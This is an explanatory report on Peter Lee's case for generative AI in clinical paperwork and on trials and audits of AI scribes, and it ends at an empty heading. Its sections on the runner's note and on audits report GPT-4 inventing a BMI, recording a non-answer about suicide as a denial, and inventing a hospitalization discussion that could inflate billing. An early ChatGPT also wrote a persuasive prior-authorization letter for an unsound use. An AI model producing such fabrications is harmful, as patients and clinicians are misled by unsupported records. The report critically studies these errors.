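# Peter Lee on generative AI for clinical notes, billing and prior authorization

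## Lee's case for starting with paperwork

Peter Lee is a computer scientist at Microsoft who argues that paperwork is one of the best places for medicine to start using generative AI, meaning software that writes text in response to plain-language instructions. He was the company's corporate vice president for research and incubations in 2023 and is now president of Microsoft Science. From the autumn of 2022 he had early access to GPT-4, the language model that Microsoft's partner OpenAI released the following March, and both companies asked him to find out what it might do to healthcare. *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (Lee, Goldberg and Kohane, 2023), which he wrote with a journalist and a Harvard physician, printed long exchanges with the model and proposed uses for it across medicine. *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (Lee, Bubeck and Petro, 2023),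 a shorter account for doctors in the New England Journal of Medicine, used note-taking as its first worked example. Lee introduced his 2025 podcast series, *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, as a look back at what he and his co-authors had got right and wrong in the book.

GeekWire reported in March 2023 that, of all the uses Lee saw for GPT-4, he thought most about easing documentation and similar burdens. He returned to the subject in the podcast episode *Real-world healthcare AI development and deployment* (2025), saying that he and his co-authors had picked out paperwork as "one of the best early avenues to pursue". His guests were Matthew Lungren, chief scientific officer of Microsoft's health business, and Seth Hain of Epic, probably the largest maker of electronic health record software for clinics and hospitals.

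### What doctors write, and for whom

A clinical note is the written record of a patient's visit: what the patient reported, what the examination found, what the doctor thinks is wrong and what happens next. The next doctor to see the patient relies on it, as do several people who never see the patient. Christopher Longhurst, a pediatrician and senior executive at UC San Diego Health, said in the podcast's first episode that notes serve billing, compliance and legal purposes as well as care (Lee, Murray and Longhurst, *The reality of generative AI in the clinic*, 2025).

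A billing code is a standard label for a service or diagnosis, and it determines what the insurer pays the provider (the doctor, clinic or hospital). For instance, 93010 stands for an electrocardiogram report, and 85610 for a test of how long blood takes to clot. Back-office staff assign the codes from the record of the visit, so a visit is harder to bill for if the doctor documents it thinly.

Prior authorization is the approval a provider must get from an insurer before the insurer will pay for certain tests, drugs or treatments. The doctor's office sends a request with a clinical justification, and the insurer approves or refuses it. If the insurer refuses, the office can send more evidence, or the doctor can choose an alternative.

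American doctors write so much partly because all these readers want something from the same few pages, and partly because records went digital. By Lee's figures, fewer than 15 percent of health records were digital in 2001, and well over 99 percent are now. Doctors do the typing themselves, either in front of the patient or at home in the evening, which they call "pajama time". Longhurst estimated that a busy primary care clinician spends one to two hours a day on this evening work, only about 15 minutes of it on patients' messages and most of the rest on notes.

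Lee writes in the book that paperwork takes up "over 49 percent of the working day of many doctors and nurses". He credits "several major studies" without naming them there, but references appear just below, in a list of statistics on the burden. Lee asked GPT-4 for the list, printed its answer and added the footnotes himself. According to the list, doctors spend 51 percent of the workday on electronic records and desk work and 49 percent with patients. Lee's footnote cites a paper in Health Affairs by Tai-Seale and colleagues, whose title reports an even split between seeing patients and "desktop medicine". About half is therefore a fair estimate for doctors, but it is too high for nurses, whose documentation takes 33 percent of the day according to the same list.

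Desk work also includes reading, and Hain remarked that the average medical record is now about as long as a short novel. Software that drafts notes can help with only part of that half of the day.

GPT-4's list should have been checked more carefully. GPT-4 dated the Health Affairs study to 2016, but the footnote gives April 2017. It placed the nursing figure in the Journal of General Internal Medicine, but the footnote cites an article in Applied Clinical Informatics. It dated a survey to 2020, but the footnote cites one from 2022. These small errors don't refute the claim that doctors do a great deal of desk work, but expert authors published them in a book whose argument relies on people catching the machine's mistakes.

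### The argument

Lee never sets his case out in numbered form, but it comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. Paperwork is a large cause of burnout among doctors and nurses.
2. A general-purpose language model can do much of that paperwork.
3. Human review, helped by a second AI check, can catch the model's errors.
4. Errors in paperwork endanger patients less than errors in diagnosis.

So paperwork is a good place to start.

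Lee explicitly states the claims about burnout, capability and checking, but mostly leaves the reader to supply the claim about danger. Without that claim, the argument shows only that paperwork is a useful place to start.

Burnout means work-related exhaustion and detachment. In the book, Lee treats it as the direct result of paperwork, but on the podcast he says more mildly that paperwork is a big contributor. His evidence is largely clinicians' own reports, such as a survey in GPT-4's list in which 70 percent of physicians said that electronic records contribute greatly to burnout. This is decent evidence that doctors resent electronic records, but it doesn't establish that burnout would fall if AI wrote the notes, because hospitals might fill the time doctors save with more patients. Lee acknowledged this problem in a conversation with Sara Murray, chief health AI officer at UC San Francisco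 Health, when he said that efficiency gains in healthcare sometimes just lead to heavier caseloads.

### From conversation to note

The book uses demonstrations to support the claim that a language model can do the work. Lee took a transcript from a public dataset, in which a doctor sees a 20-year-old runner whose family is worried about her eating. He had GPT-4 turn it into a clinical note, an email to the patient and a justification for the insurer. To his credit, he mostly printed the model's first reply rather than picking the best of several, but the demonstrations cover only one patient. Lee and colleagues mention in the journal article that they also experimented with real recorded visits, which they left out to protect privacy.

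Products now do this routinely, which is better evidence. Before using an ambient documentation tool, or AI scribe, the clinician asks the patient's permission to record. A microphone picks up both voices during the visit, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then drafts the note from the transcript in the doctor's usual format, and it may add billing codes or instructions for the patient. The draft becomes the record of the visit only after the clinician reads, corrects and signs it.

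Drafting was the hard step for years because it requires picking out what belongs in the note. People in an exam room don't talk only about medicine, and they don't follow the order of a clinical note. In Lungren's example, a patient who comes in about knee pain also talks about a cousin's wedding, the next vacation and a sick dog.

Nuance, which had sold medical dictation software for about 25 years, had been working on this since roughly 2013. Its product was DAX (Dragon Ambient eXperience). For a long time, Lungren said, a person had to work out from the transcript what should go into the note, which could not scale because every extra visit needed more human attention. Microsoft agreed to buy Nuance in 2021. When Lee wrote the book, he thought good products of this kind existed but were not yet widely used.

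GPT-4 could do both the sorting and the writing. By March 2023, Nuance was building GPT-4 into its note-taking system. Microsoft Research's *AI and the Future of Health* describes the resulting product, DAX Express, as drafting notes automatically after the visit. Lee's account gives little attention to how this changed human review. Nobody worked between the transcript and the doctor anymore, so the doctor was the only person who read the draft.

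The product, renamed DAX Copilot, grew to 500 institutional customers by early 2025, according to Lungren. Microsoft has since merged it into Dragon Copilot, which Lee describes as a full workflow product. Joe Petro, Lee's co-author on the journal article, told PMWC, a precision-medicine conference, that Dragon Copilot now serves nurses and radiologists as well as physicians. Petro also said that clinicians report a 70 percent improvement in work-life balance, a figure that comes from the product's seller.

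Nuance also has more competitors now. Lee observed that generative AI was a threat to the company as well as an opportunity, since almost anyone could now build a note-taking product. Hain said that customers were already drafting more than a million notes a month with Epic's generative AI. Lungren had seen generative AI used for all the other paperwork in the book, such as prior authorization requests and referral letters, with perhaps a dozen startups selling products for each kind.

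The tools are best suited to outpatient visits, where doctor and patient settle everything in one conversation. Murray said in 2025 that her hospital had not yet given them to doctors on the wards, who mostly revise the previous day's note and often make decisions hours after seeing the patient, when test results arrive. Nurses record numbers in columns, and to use a scribe they would have to read blood pressures aloud. The claim that the tools can do the work has held up well within those limits.

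### Who catches the mistakes

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that their source material does not support. Lee says in the book that people will always have to review what GPT-4 writes, and that any medical use must include a step for verifying it.

He also admits that this is hard because the wrong answers almost always look right. He asks how anyone could know that a note was fine, even when it was, without reviewing it really carefully. In the journal article, Lee and colleagues raise a similar question and leave it open: how much more fact checking than proofreading will a reader have to do? A doctor can proofread a draft faster than write one, but checking each statement against the memory of a conversation, at the end of a day with 20 of them, may save no time.

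His second safeguard is to check the draft in a separate session of GPT-4. The user gives it the transcript and the draft and asks which facts in the draft do not appear in the transcript. The session has to be separate because, in Lee's experience, GPT-4 has trouble acknowledging mistakes in the conversation where it made them. In his example, the check caught a body-mass index that an early version had invented. He also imagines an "AI verifier" as a regular fourth party to the visit, which would check the doctor's work too.

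The idea is sensible, but the check as he words it covers only additions. It would miss a symptom that the draft left out. It would also miss a drug name that the speech recognition misheard, because the transcript would contain the same error.

The book contains a small example of the problem that Lee doesn't address. When he asked GPT-4 to justify the runner's blood tests to her insurer, it wrote that she had a history of anorexia nervosa, though nobody in the printed conversation names that diagnosis. The diagnosis is very likely correct, and a busy doctor would probably let it through, but the review exists to catch unsupported statements like this one. As a test, Murray asked an early version of ChatGPT for a letter requesting prior authorization of a blood thinner for insomnia, a use for which no doctor would prescribe it. The letter was so persuasive that she searched the medical literature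 in case she had missed something. A few months later, ChatGPT responded to the same request with a lecture on ethics.

Epic has tried to make checking easier. When its software suggests a billing code to back-office staff, it links to the passage in the record that justifies the code, so they can read the passage before accepting. That seems a more realistic safeguard than asking people to scrutinize everything equally.

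### Is paperwork the safest place to start?

Lee's own words only partly support "safest" as a summary of his position. He says "best" or "great" instead. In O'Reilly's contents list for *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, chapter 7, "The Ultimate Paperwork Shredder", ends with a section headed "The healthcare 'back-office' is a great place to start". The section before it is about whether GPT-4 can be trusted with health business decisions, so trust was clearly on his mind. But in the passage from that chapter that he reads aloud on the podcast, he argues that AI help is crucial because the rules and forms of American healthcare have grown beyond what any one person can master. That argument is based on complexity and would hold even if the stakes were high.

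He comes closest to arguing from safety in a talk to healthcare professionals, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *'It can be life or death'* (2023). According to the article, early deployments had mostly been in administration rather than clinical decisions because of the risk of hallucination. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it explains what hospitals had done more than what Lee thought they should do. In the same talk, he recommended that doctors and nurses do their own work first and then bring in AI as a "second set of eyes", which is the opposite of the order they follow with an AI scribe.

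Lee's explanation in the book of why note-writing tools had been slow to spread counts against the safety reading. He says that accurate notes are extremely hard to automate and that "the cost of mistakes can be very high".

The danger of an error depends on the type of paperwork. A wrong billing code costs somebody money, and a mishandled prior authorization request can delay treatment. An error in a clinical note can mislead the next doctor who uses it to make a diagnosis. The claim that paperwork is less dangerous is therefore strong for the back office, which Lee's heading names, but much weaker for clinical notes, which DAX was built to write.

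A better defense of starting with notes, though Lee doesn't put it this way, is that the doctor was in the room and can check the draft. A doctor who reads it an hour after the visit knows what the patient said, but may have no independent way to tell whether an AI's diagnosis is right. Like Lee, the physician Robert Wachter concluded that documentation, not diagnosis, was the right entry point for AI in medicine, and he explained why in an April podcast from Medical Economics (2026).

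### Lee's later verdict, and his stake in it

Looking back in 2025, Lee counted AI that listens to visits and writes notes among the book's "slam dunks". He was right, but he had predicted only that people would use such tools. Early products were already on the market when he made the prediction, as he noted, and one of them belonged to his employer. Wide use is not evidence that the tools relieve burnout or that doctors catch the tools' errors.

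By 2026 the subjects had shifted. The outline of a March interview, Lifers with Christina Farr's *President of Microsoft Science saw ChatGPT coming* (2026), lists a segment on the hidden costs of ambient scribes and the risk of upcoding, which means billing for a better-paid service than the visit warrants. It lists another on the displacement of administrative staff and of the people who review requests for insurers. The episode's description also lists a discussion of how AI could help clinics see more patients, which is in some tension with the worry about caseloads that Lee had voiced a year earlier.

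Lee has acknowledged his commercial interest in this work. In the book he calls clinical paperwork a business opportunity for Microsoft as well as part of its mission, and in the journal article he and his co-authors admit their "bias as employees of the entities that created GPT-4". According to the book's opening note, Microsoft and OpenAI had no editorial control over it. Lee's interest is more direct than a researcher's usually is because he also oversaw Microsoft's teams for new lines of business, the largest of them in healthcare and life sciences.

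The same caution applies to the podcast. Microsoft produces it, and on these questions Lee interviewed a Microsoft executive, an executive at Microsoft's partner Epic, and Longhurst, whose hospital was one of the first two in the country to use GPT inside Epic's records. Murray, the guest least connected to Microsoft, told him that scribes had made clinic work feel more manageable at her hospital but had not saved doctors enough time to see more patients.

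## Effects on doctors' time and burnout

In the best studies to date, doctors who use an AI scribe save between a few minutes and about 20 minutes a day on notes, and they report less exhaustion. The drop in exhaustion looks more impressive than the time saving but is harder to interpret, because these doctors know they have the tool and most of them asked for it.

### The randomized trials

Lukac, Turner and colleagues at UCLA ran the first randomized trial, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). They assigned 238 outpatient doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes, for two months from November 2024. The main outcome was the time a doctor spent writing each note.

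Nabla users cut that time by 9.5 percent compared with the control group. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 1.8 to 17.2 percent. DAX users cut it by 1.7 percent, with an interval from a 9.4 percent decrease to a 5.9 percent increase. The trial gives no good evidence that DAX saved time, though it doesn't rule out a saving about as large as Nabla's.

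According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average Nabla user went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds a note, or just under eight minutes over a day of 20 visits. For DAX, the difference was 5 seconds a note, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*, or less than two minutes over the same day.

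These averages may understate the benefit to a doctor who uses a scribe constantly, because doctors turned Nabla on in only 29.5 percent of visits and DAX in 33.5 percent. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits where it was on, it saved about 78 seconds in each, or 26 minutes over 20 visits. A doctor who used it constantly would probably save less per visit, since doctors presumably turned it on where it helped most.

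Both scribe groups also did better than the control group on burnout questionnaires. On the Mini-Z, a survey of burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50, DAX users gained 2.83 points (interval 1.28 to 4.37) and Nabla users 2.69 (1.14 to 4.23). On a work exhaustion scale from 0 to 4, scores fell by 0.32 with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. DAX users, who saved almost no time, therefore improved at least as much as Nabla users, who saved some. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the burnout results, which were secondary outcomes.

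The University of Wisconsin trial focused on well-being. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe giving Abridge's AI scribe to 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants over 24 weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Burnout, scored from 1 to 5 by combining exhaustion and disengagement, fell by 0.44 points (interval 0.25 to 0.62), or about 20 percent according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Professional fulfillment, the other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points, which did not pass the trial's threshold.

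Participants also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (interval 10 to 33), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. After-hours record work fell by half an hour a day, but a few extreme observations account for much of that. When the researchers dropped the top 3 percent, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. UW Health's publicity piece, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, says the tool saves 30 minutes of documentation a day, which matches the fragile after-hours figure rather than the 22 minutes saved on notes. It also quotes an executive who calls the trial's data "indisputable".

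In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers try two products in random order. Burnout scores fell with both, but every participant had a scribe, so the trial can't show how much of the fall the scribes caused. Users preferred one product, which saved them about three minutes more a day on notes, but burnout did not fall meaningfully more with it than with the other. After-hours time hardly changed.

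### Five medical centers

A much larger comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, appeared in April 2026. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centers, 1,809 of whom got DAX Copilot or one of two competing scribes. They measured how each clinician's time on records changed after getting a scribe, then subtracted the change among colleagues without one over the same months. This method removes lasting differences between clinicians and trends that affect everyone. But at four of the five centers clinicians chose whether to get a scribe, and the method can't remove every difference between those who want one and those who don't.

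For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation (interval 13.7 to 18.3), a cut of about 10 percent. Their total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3 percent. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the time saved went into other record work, such as checking documentation and answering messages, but they did not measure where it went.

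After-hours work started at about three and a half hours for every eight scheduled hours and fell by only 3 minutes, which was not statistically significant. A few of the alternative analyses did find a significant drop, so scribes may slightly reduce after-hours work, but most of it remains.

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved more, about 27 minutes of documentation. Only about a third of those with access used it that often. These heavy users may be the people whose visits suit the tool best, so hospitals that push the rest to use it more might not save them as much time.

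The study has the advantage of size, and its estimate for documentation falls between UCLA's and Wisconsin's. However, its clinicians got their scribes between June 2023 and August 2025, and the products have changed since. The most reliable estimates also cover only the first five months of use.

### Bigger effects, weaker designs

The most widely quoted burnout figures come from surveys of clinicians before and after they started using a scribe. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 263 clinicians at six health systems. After 30 days with Abridge's tool, the share reporting burnout had fallen from 51.9 to 38.8 percent. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk and colleagues, 2025) studied pilots at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts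 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Burnout fell further at Mass General Brigham, from 52.6 to 30.7 percent at 84 days, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

Neither study had a control group, so some of the improvement may have happened without the software. In the UCLA trial, a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown Nabla saving 41 seconds a note, but doctors would probably have saved 18 of those seconds without it. Burnout scores are probably even less reliable without a control group, because people tend to volunteer for help when work is most miserable, and some of them would feel better a month later without any help.

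Low response rates can distort the results even more. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) gives the rates as 22 percent at 84 days for Mass General Brigham and 11 percent for Emory. If burnout among the 78 percent of Mass General Brigham's users who didn't answer had stayed at the starting rate of 52.6 percent, burnout across the whole pilot would have been about 48 percent, a fall of 5 points instead of 22. That assumption is pessimistic, but the survey can't rule it out, since doctors who gave up on the tool after a week have little reason to answer questions about it.

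Ties to vendors can bias results even when no one falsifies anything. A company can steer researchers toward its most satisfied customers, and a hospital that owns part of a company has a reason to publicize good results sooner than bad ones. Rotenstein and colleagues disclose that Mass General Brigham had an investment in Abridge during the five-center study, though excluding the hospital system's data did not weaken their results. The Wisconsin team paid for its licenses and took no money from the vendor, and the UCLA team lists no vendor among its funders.

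Doctors also overestimate how much time they save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* compared software logs with doctors' own reports in a single medical group. The logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, and only for the heavier users, but most doctors said they saved hours a week outside clinic. Burnout did not change significantly.

Time savings at single hospitals vary widely. Rotenstein and colleagues cite one study that found 20 percent less time in notes and 30 percent less after-hours work, much larger reductions than they estimated themselves. They also cite Tierney and colleagues' (2024) early report on the Permanente Medical Group's large deployment as consistent with their own finding that after-hours work changes little.

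Reviews that pooled the literature reached cautious conclusions. *Beyond Time Saved*, which proposes a framework for evaluating AI clinical documentation, cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload across 14 studies of generally low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports prediction intervals for burnout, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new setting, and that range includes the possibility of no effect. A hospital that buys an AI scribe therefore cannot count on the results that Olson or You reported.

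### An earlier surprise with patients' messages

Researchers at UC San Diego had already distinguished time from effort in another task, answering patients' messages. Doctors there get many of these through the electronic record, and the hospital had GPT draft the replies. Ming Tai-Seale led a study, published in 2024, that randomly assigned doctors to start getting the drafts early or late. Some had to give up the tool for a month for the comparison.

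Longhurst told Lee that he had expected the drafts to save time, "and I was wrong". A busy primary care clinician might get 30 messages a day and spend about 30 seconds on each, so even a perfect tool could not have saved much time. With the drafts, each message still took about 30 seconds, but the replies were two to three times longer. The doctors said the work took less mental effort, and Longhurst compared it to editing someone else's copy instead of facing a blank screen.

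Lee called the lack of time savings a surprise when he summed up the recorded conversation. He had noticed that doctors with the feature "just don't want to give it up", and he had asked Longhurst whether the lack of time savings was a problem, given the shortage of healthcare workers. Longhurst replied that the better target was administrative work, above all the notes doctors write after hours. The five-center study has since found little change there either.

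### Less effort, or high hopes?

Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-center study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the small time savings were unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. Her study did not measure burnout itself.

A draft may remove the tiring part of the work even when it doesn't shorten it. A doctor without a scribe has to listen, remember and type at once, or reconstruct the conversation hours later. Murray described colleagues at UCSF who had always finished their notes on time, typing while patients talked, but still felt tremendous relief once they could look at the patient instead. The UCLA results fit this account. DAX users saved no measurable time, but their scores on a task-load scale from 0 to 400 fell by about 40 points (interval 8 to 72) compared with the control group.

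But the same numbers would appear if doctors simply expected to feel better, and a trial can't hide from doctors whether they have a scribe. The Wisconsin trial accepted only people willing to use one, and UCLA recruited through department emails and referrals from leaders. Participants who wanted the tool and had to wait may have been disappointed, which would widen the gap between the groups. Randomization doesn't prevent this when the outcome is a questionnaire. In Wisconsin, the ten participants interviewed said after-hours work was rare once they had the scribe, but the measured reduction did not hold when extreme observations were removed.

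Some details suggest that expectation alone does not explain the benefit. A benefit caused by novelty should fade, and the Wisconsin researchers saw no sign of this during the trial, although 24 weeks is not very long. Exhaustion fell clearly but professional fulfillment hardly rose, whereas general enthusiasm would probably have improved both. In the trial by Chowdhury and colleagues, the product that users liked more did not reduce burnout more.

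Lower mental effort is probably a real benefit, but doctors' expectations probably exaggerate it. How much of the improvement comes from each is still unknown. Counting how many doctors quit or cut their hours would help, since those numbers don't depend on how doctors feel when they fill in a survey.

### Where the saved time goes

UCSF has tried to prevent the heavier caseloads that Lee worried about. Murray said the hospital had told its clinicians explicitly that the scribe was there to improve their experience of work, and that they were not expected to see more patients.

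In the five-center study, which included UCSF and which Murray co-authored, clinicians delivered about half a visit more per week with a scribe than without one (interval 0.17 to 0.81), an increase of 1.7 percent. The increase is relative to clinicians without scribes, not a rise over time. Unadjusted average weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians who got scribes and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the rest. Heavy users delivered one extra visit a week, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants delivered nearly two.

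That is a small change, and it hardly looks like the treadmill that Lee feared. But none of the five centers required clinicians to see extra patients in exchange for a scribe, so the study can't show what happens when an employer does. Clinicians at academic centers also see fewer patients than most doctors elsewhere. The risk is greater at a practice that has thin margins, pays for the software itself and wants to recoup the cost.

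Hospitals can pay for an AI scribe with revenue from extra visits, and those that already pay for human scribes can also save money by replacing them. Wisconsin's health system used its AI scribe to replace remote human scribes, and the number of clinicians with a human scribe fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann put the savings at $4.4 million.

### What patients get out of it

Patients mostly accept the tools. At UCLA, fewer than 10 percent declined to have their visits recorded, and only 22 patients declined in the whole Wisconsin trial. Wisconsin patients who were interviewed found their clinicians more attentive and their explanations clearer. However, only 20 of the 856 patients invited took part, so they are likely to be people who wanted to comment on their care. Patients in an Australian pilot, described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*,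 also had a largely positive experience.

The UCLA data allow a stronger test, because doctors were randomly assigned to have a scribe or not. Researchers have registered an analysis of that trial, ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, which compares the experience of patients whose doctors had either scribe with that of patients whose doctors had none.

There is almost no evidence on whether AI scribes make patients healthier. The UCLA team recorded one mild safety event in two months and called for longer studies of the quality and cost of care. Murray said UCSF makes scribes optional for its doctors partly because "we don't have sufficient data that the outcomes are markedly better".

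## Errors in notes and changes in billing

Using AI for paperwork is low-risk only if its errors do little harm or someone reliably catches them. AI drafts are about as good as doctors' own notes in the limited direct comparisons available. But some errors in the drafts could change a patient's care, and it is unknown how many of these errors doctors catch. Bills have also gone up at hospitals that use the tools, and nobody has shown how much of the rise is legitimate.

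### The runner's note

Lee and colleagues printed the transcript of the runner's visit along with GPT-4's note and the second session's check, so readers can verify the result. They ran the example in December 2022 on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. The patient has her back to the scale when the clinician weighs her, and the clinician never reads the number aloud, but GPT-4 gave the patient a body-mass index (BMI) of 14.8, which is dangerously low. The table compares the note with the transcript and the second session's list of unsupported facts.

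| GPT-4's note | The transcript | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Her BMI is 14.8 | Nobody states her weight or BMI | Flagged |
| She denies feeling suicidal | The clinician asks, and she doesn't answer | Missed |
| Her mother accompanied her | The clinician suggests having her mother come in | Missed |
| The clinician discussed possible hospitalization with her and her mother | Nobody mentions hospitalization, and the transcript ends before her mother joins them | Missed |
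| The clinician ordered some blood tests | The clinician proposes checking electrolytes and blood count | Wrongly flagged as tests the clinician had not specified |

Lee and colleagues count the BMI as a hallucination that GPT-4 spotted, which is a little generous, because GPT-4 didn't say the number was invented. It assumed that the figure came from the patient's weight and height, and it recommended attributing it to the clinician's measurement or estimate. The clinician then supplied a weight of 87 pounds, and GPT-4 wrote in the revised note that this weight and a height of 5 feet 5 inches resulted in a BMI of 14.8. The correct figure is about 14.5 (703 × 87 / 65², with weight in pounds and height in inches). The difference hardly matters clinically, but the made-up number is now harder to doubt because the note presents it as the result of a calculation.

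The revision also introduced an error. The clinician had told GPT-4 which blood count to list but not why, and GPT-4 wrote that the test was to assess "her anemia and possible bone marrow suppression", although nobody had mentioned anemia. Neither version of the note includes the electrolytes, which matter for a patient with an irregular heartbeat.

The line about suicide is the most serious error. When the clinician asks whether the patient is feeling suicidal, she replies that she is "busy and not concerned about happiness". Both versions of the note record this as a denial, which it is not. A colleague who read the note later would think she had given a reassuring answer.

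This single example from 2022 can't show how often current products make mistakes. When Lee and colleagues reran it on the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, the model no longer invented the BMI. The example still weakens their proposal for a second AI check, which missed three unsupported statements of the kind it was meant to find. This may be because a detail plausible enough for a model to write is also plausible enough to pass that model's check.

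### Audits of AI notes

In most audits, clinicians grade drafts from their own visits. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2026 pilot, researchers asked each physician to check ten draft notes on two different days for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and biased language. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors audited a random selection of their own notes. They found hallucinations and omissions infrequent, and considered the tool safe as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it.

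Having doctors audit their own notes makes some sense because they know what happened during the visit. But a doctor who misses an error when signing a note may well miss it again when grading the note, so these audits probably undercount errors.

Published error rates are hard to compare. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 commentary, puts reported hallucination rates at around 1 to 3 percent, but some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include inconsistencies and omissions. It also matters whether the rate is per note or per statement. If 2 percent of notes contain a hallucination, a doctor with 20 visits a day gets about two drafts with a hallucination each week. If 2 percent of individual statements are wrong and a note contains 30 of them, nearly half of all notes contain at least one error.

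*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe with a camera as well as a microphone in simulated interviews about patients' medications. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or about 2 percent, with 36 incorrect entries and 10 omissions. Nine of the incorrect entries were dates of birth, which a clinic can check against its own records. In more dangerous errors, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies and replaced one drug in a combination pill with a different drug.

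Omissions seem to be the main problem with ordinary scribes, which only listen. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products for primary care. All six left something out at least once, and none was consistently free of errors, though the researchers saw no mistakes in names or numbers.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the Australian pilot, is more useful because it compared AI notes with human ones. For each of 18 appointments, assessors scored the clinician's note and the AI scribe's note on a standard quality scale. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes did better on organization (4.67 against 3.89 out of 5) and thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94), but slightly worse on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With only 18 pairs,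 the accuracy gap could easily be due to chance. The total score is still a poor guide to safety, because good organization can offset a false statement that could harm the patient.

*For the record*, a September 2026 review, also reports that AI-generated notes score well for organization and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them, but that the notes can contain omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change how a doctor manages the patient.

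Doctors' own notes have errors too. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) points out that existing documentation is error-prone, with omissions particularly common. A doctor who reconstructs a conversation at nine in the evening will forget things that a recording would have kept. AI notes should therefore be compared with those written by tired people, not with perfect notes, and they are probably about as good on average. But doctors who write their own notes usually know which parts they are unsure of, whereas a fluent AI draft doesn't show the reader which parts may be wrong.

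### What doctors can catch when they read a draft

Doctors can compare an invented statement in the note with their memory of the conversation, but to notice an omission, they have to recall all of it independently and then check that the note includes everything important.

Software has a similar difficulty with omissions. A model can list the statements in a note that have no basis in the transcript, and that list should be short. A list of everything in the transcript that is missing from the note would be mostly small talk that the note should leave out, and someone would still have to judge which missing items matter.

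In some visits the doctor has no better information than the AI scribe. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports a test of two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician, presumably because they had also recorded the clinician's original words. In one case, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would miss that too, so the AI isn't to blame, but the doctor's review wouldn't fix the note.

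There is no direct evidence on how carefully doctors read drafts. A hospital could find out by planting errors in test drafts and counting how many its doctors correct. They might well miss many of them, because a doctor who has just read 50 good drafts has little reason to read the next one closely.

Doctors also carry the legal risk of signing a draft that contains mistakes. In *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026), experts say these mistakes can be hard to detect and could lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

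### How a note supports a bill

An error in a note can also cause an error in the bill. For an ordinary visit by an established patient, the doctor's office chooses one of five codes, from 99211 to 99215, and the higher codes pay more. Since 2021, the choice has depended on either the total time spent or the complexity of the doctor's decisions. Under the American Medical Association's guidelines, a decision about hospitalization counts as high-risk, which helps justify the top code. The discussion of hospitalization that GPT-4 invented for the runner's note could therefore raise the bill.

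More often, the note determines the code in routine ways. A note about one stable chronic illness typically supports 99213. If the doctor also deals with a second chronic illness and manages a prescription, the visit can qualify for 99214, but only if the note mentions both. A doctor who does this work but forgets to write it down receives the lower payment.

That difference is small for a single visit. Medicare's national rates for 2025 were about $89 for 99213 and $125 for 99214 in a doctor's office. Suppose a doctor bills 100 visits at 99213, for $8,900. If five of those visits are billed at 99214 instead, the total rises by 5 × $36, or $180, about 2 percent. At that rate, a doctor who sees 100 patients a week for 46 weeks would bring in roughly $8,300 more a year. Medicare patients usually pay a fifth of the fee, so each of the five would owe about $7 more.

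### Revenue after doctors get a scribe

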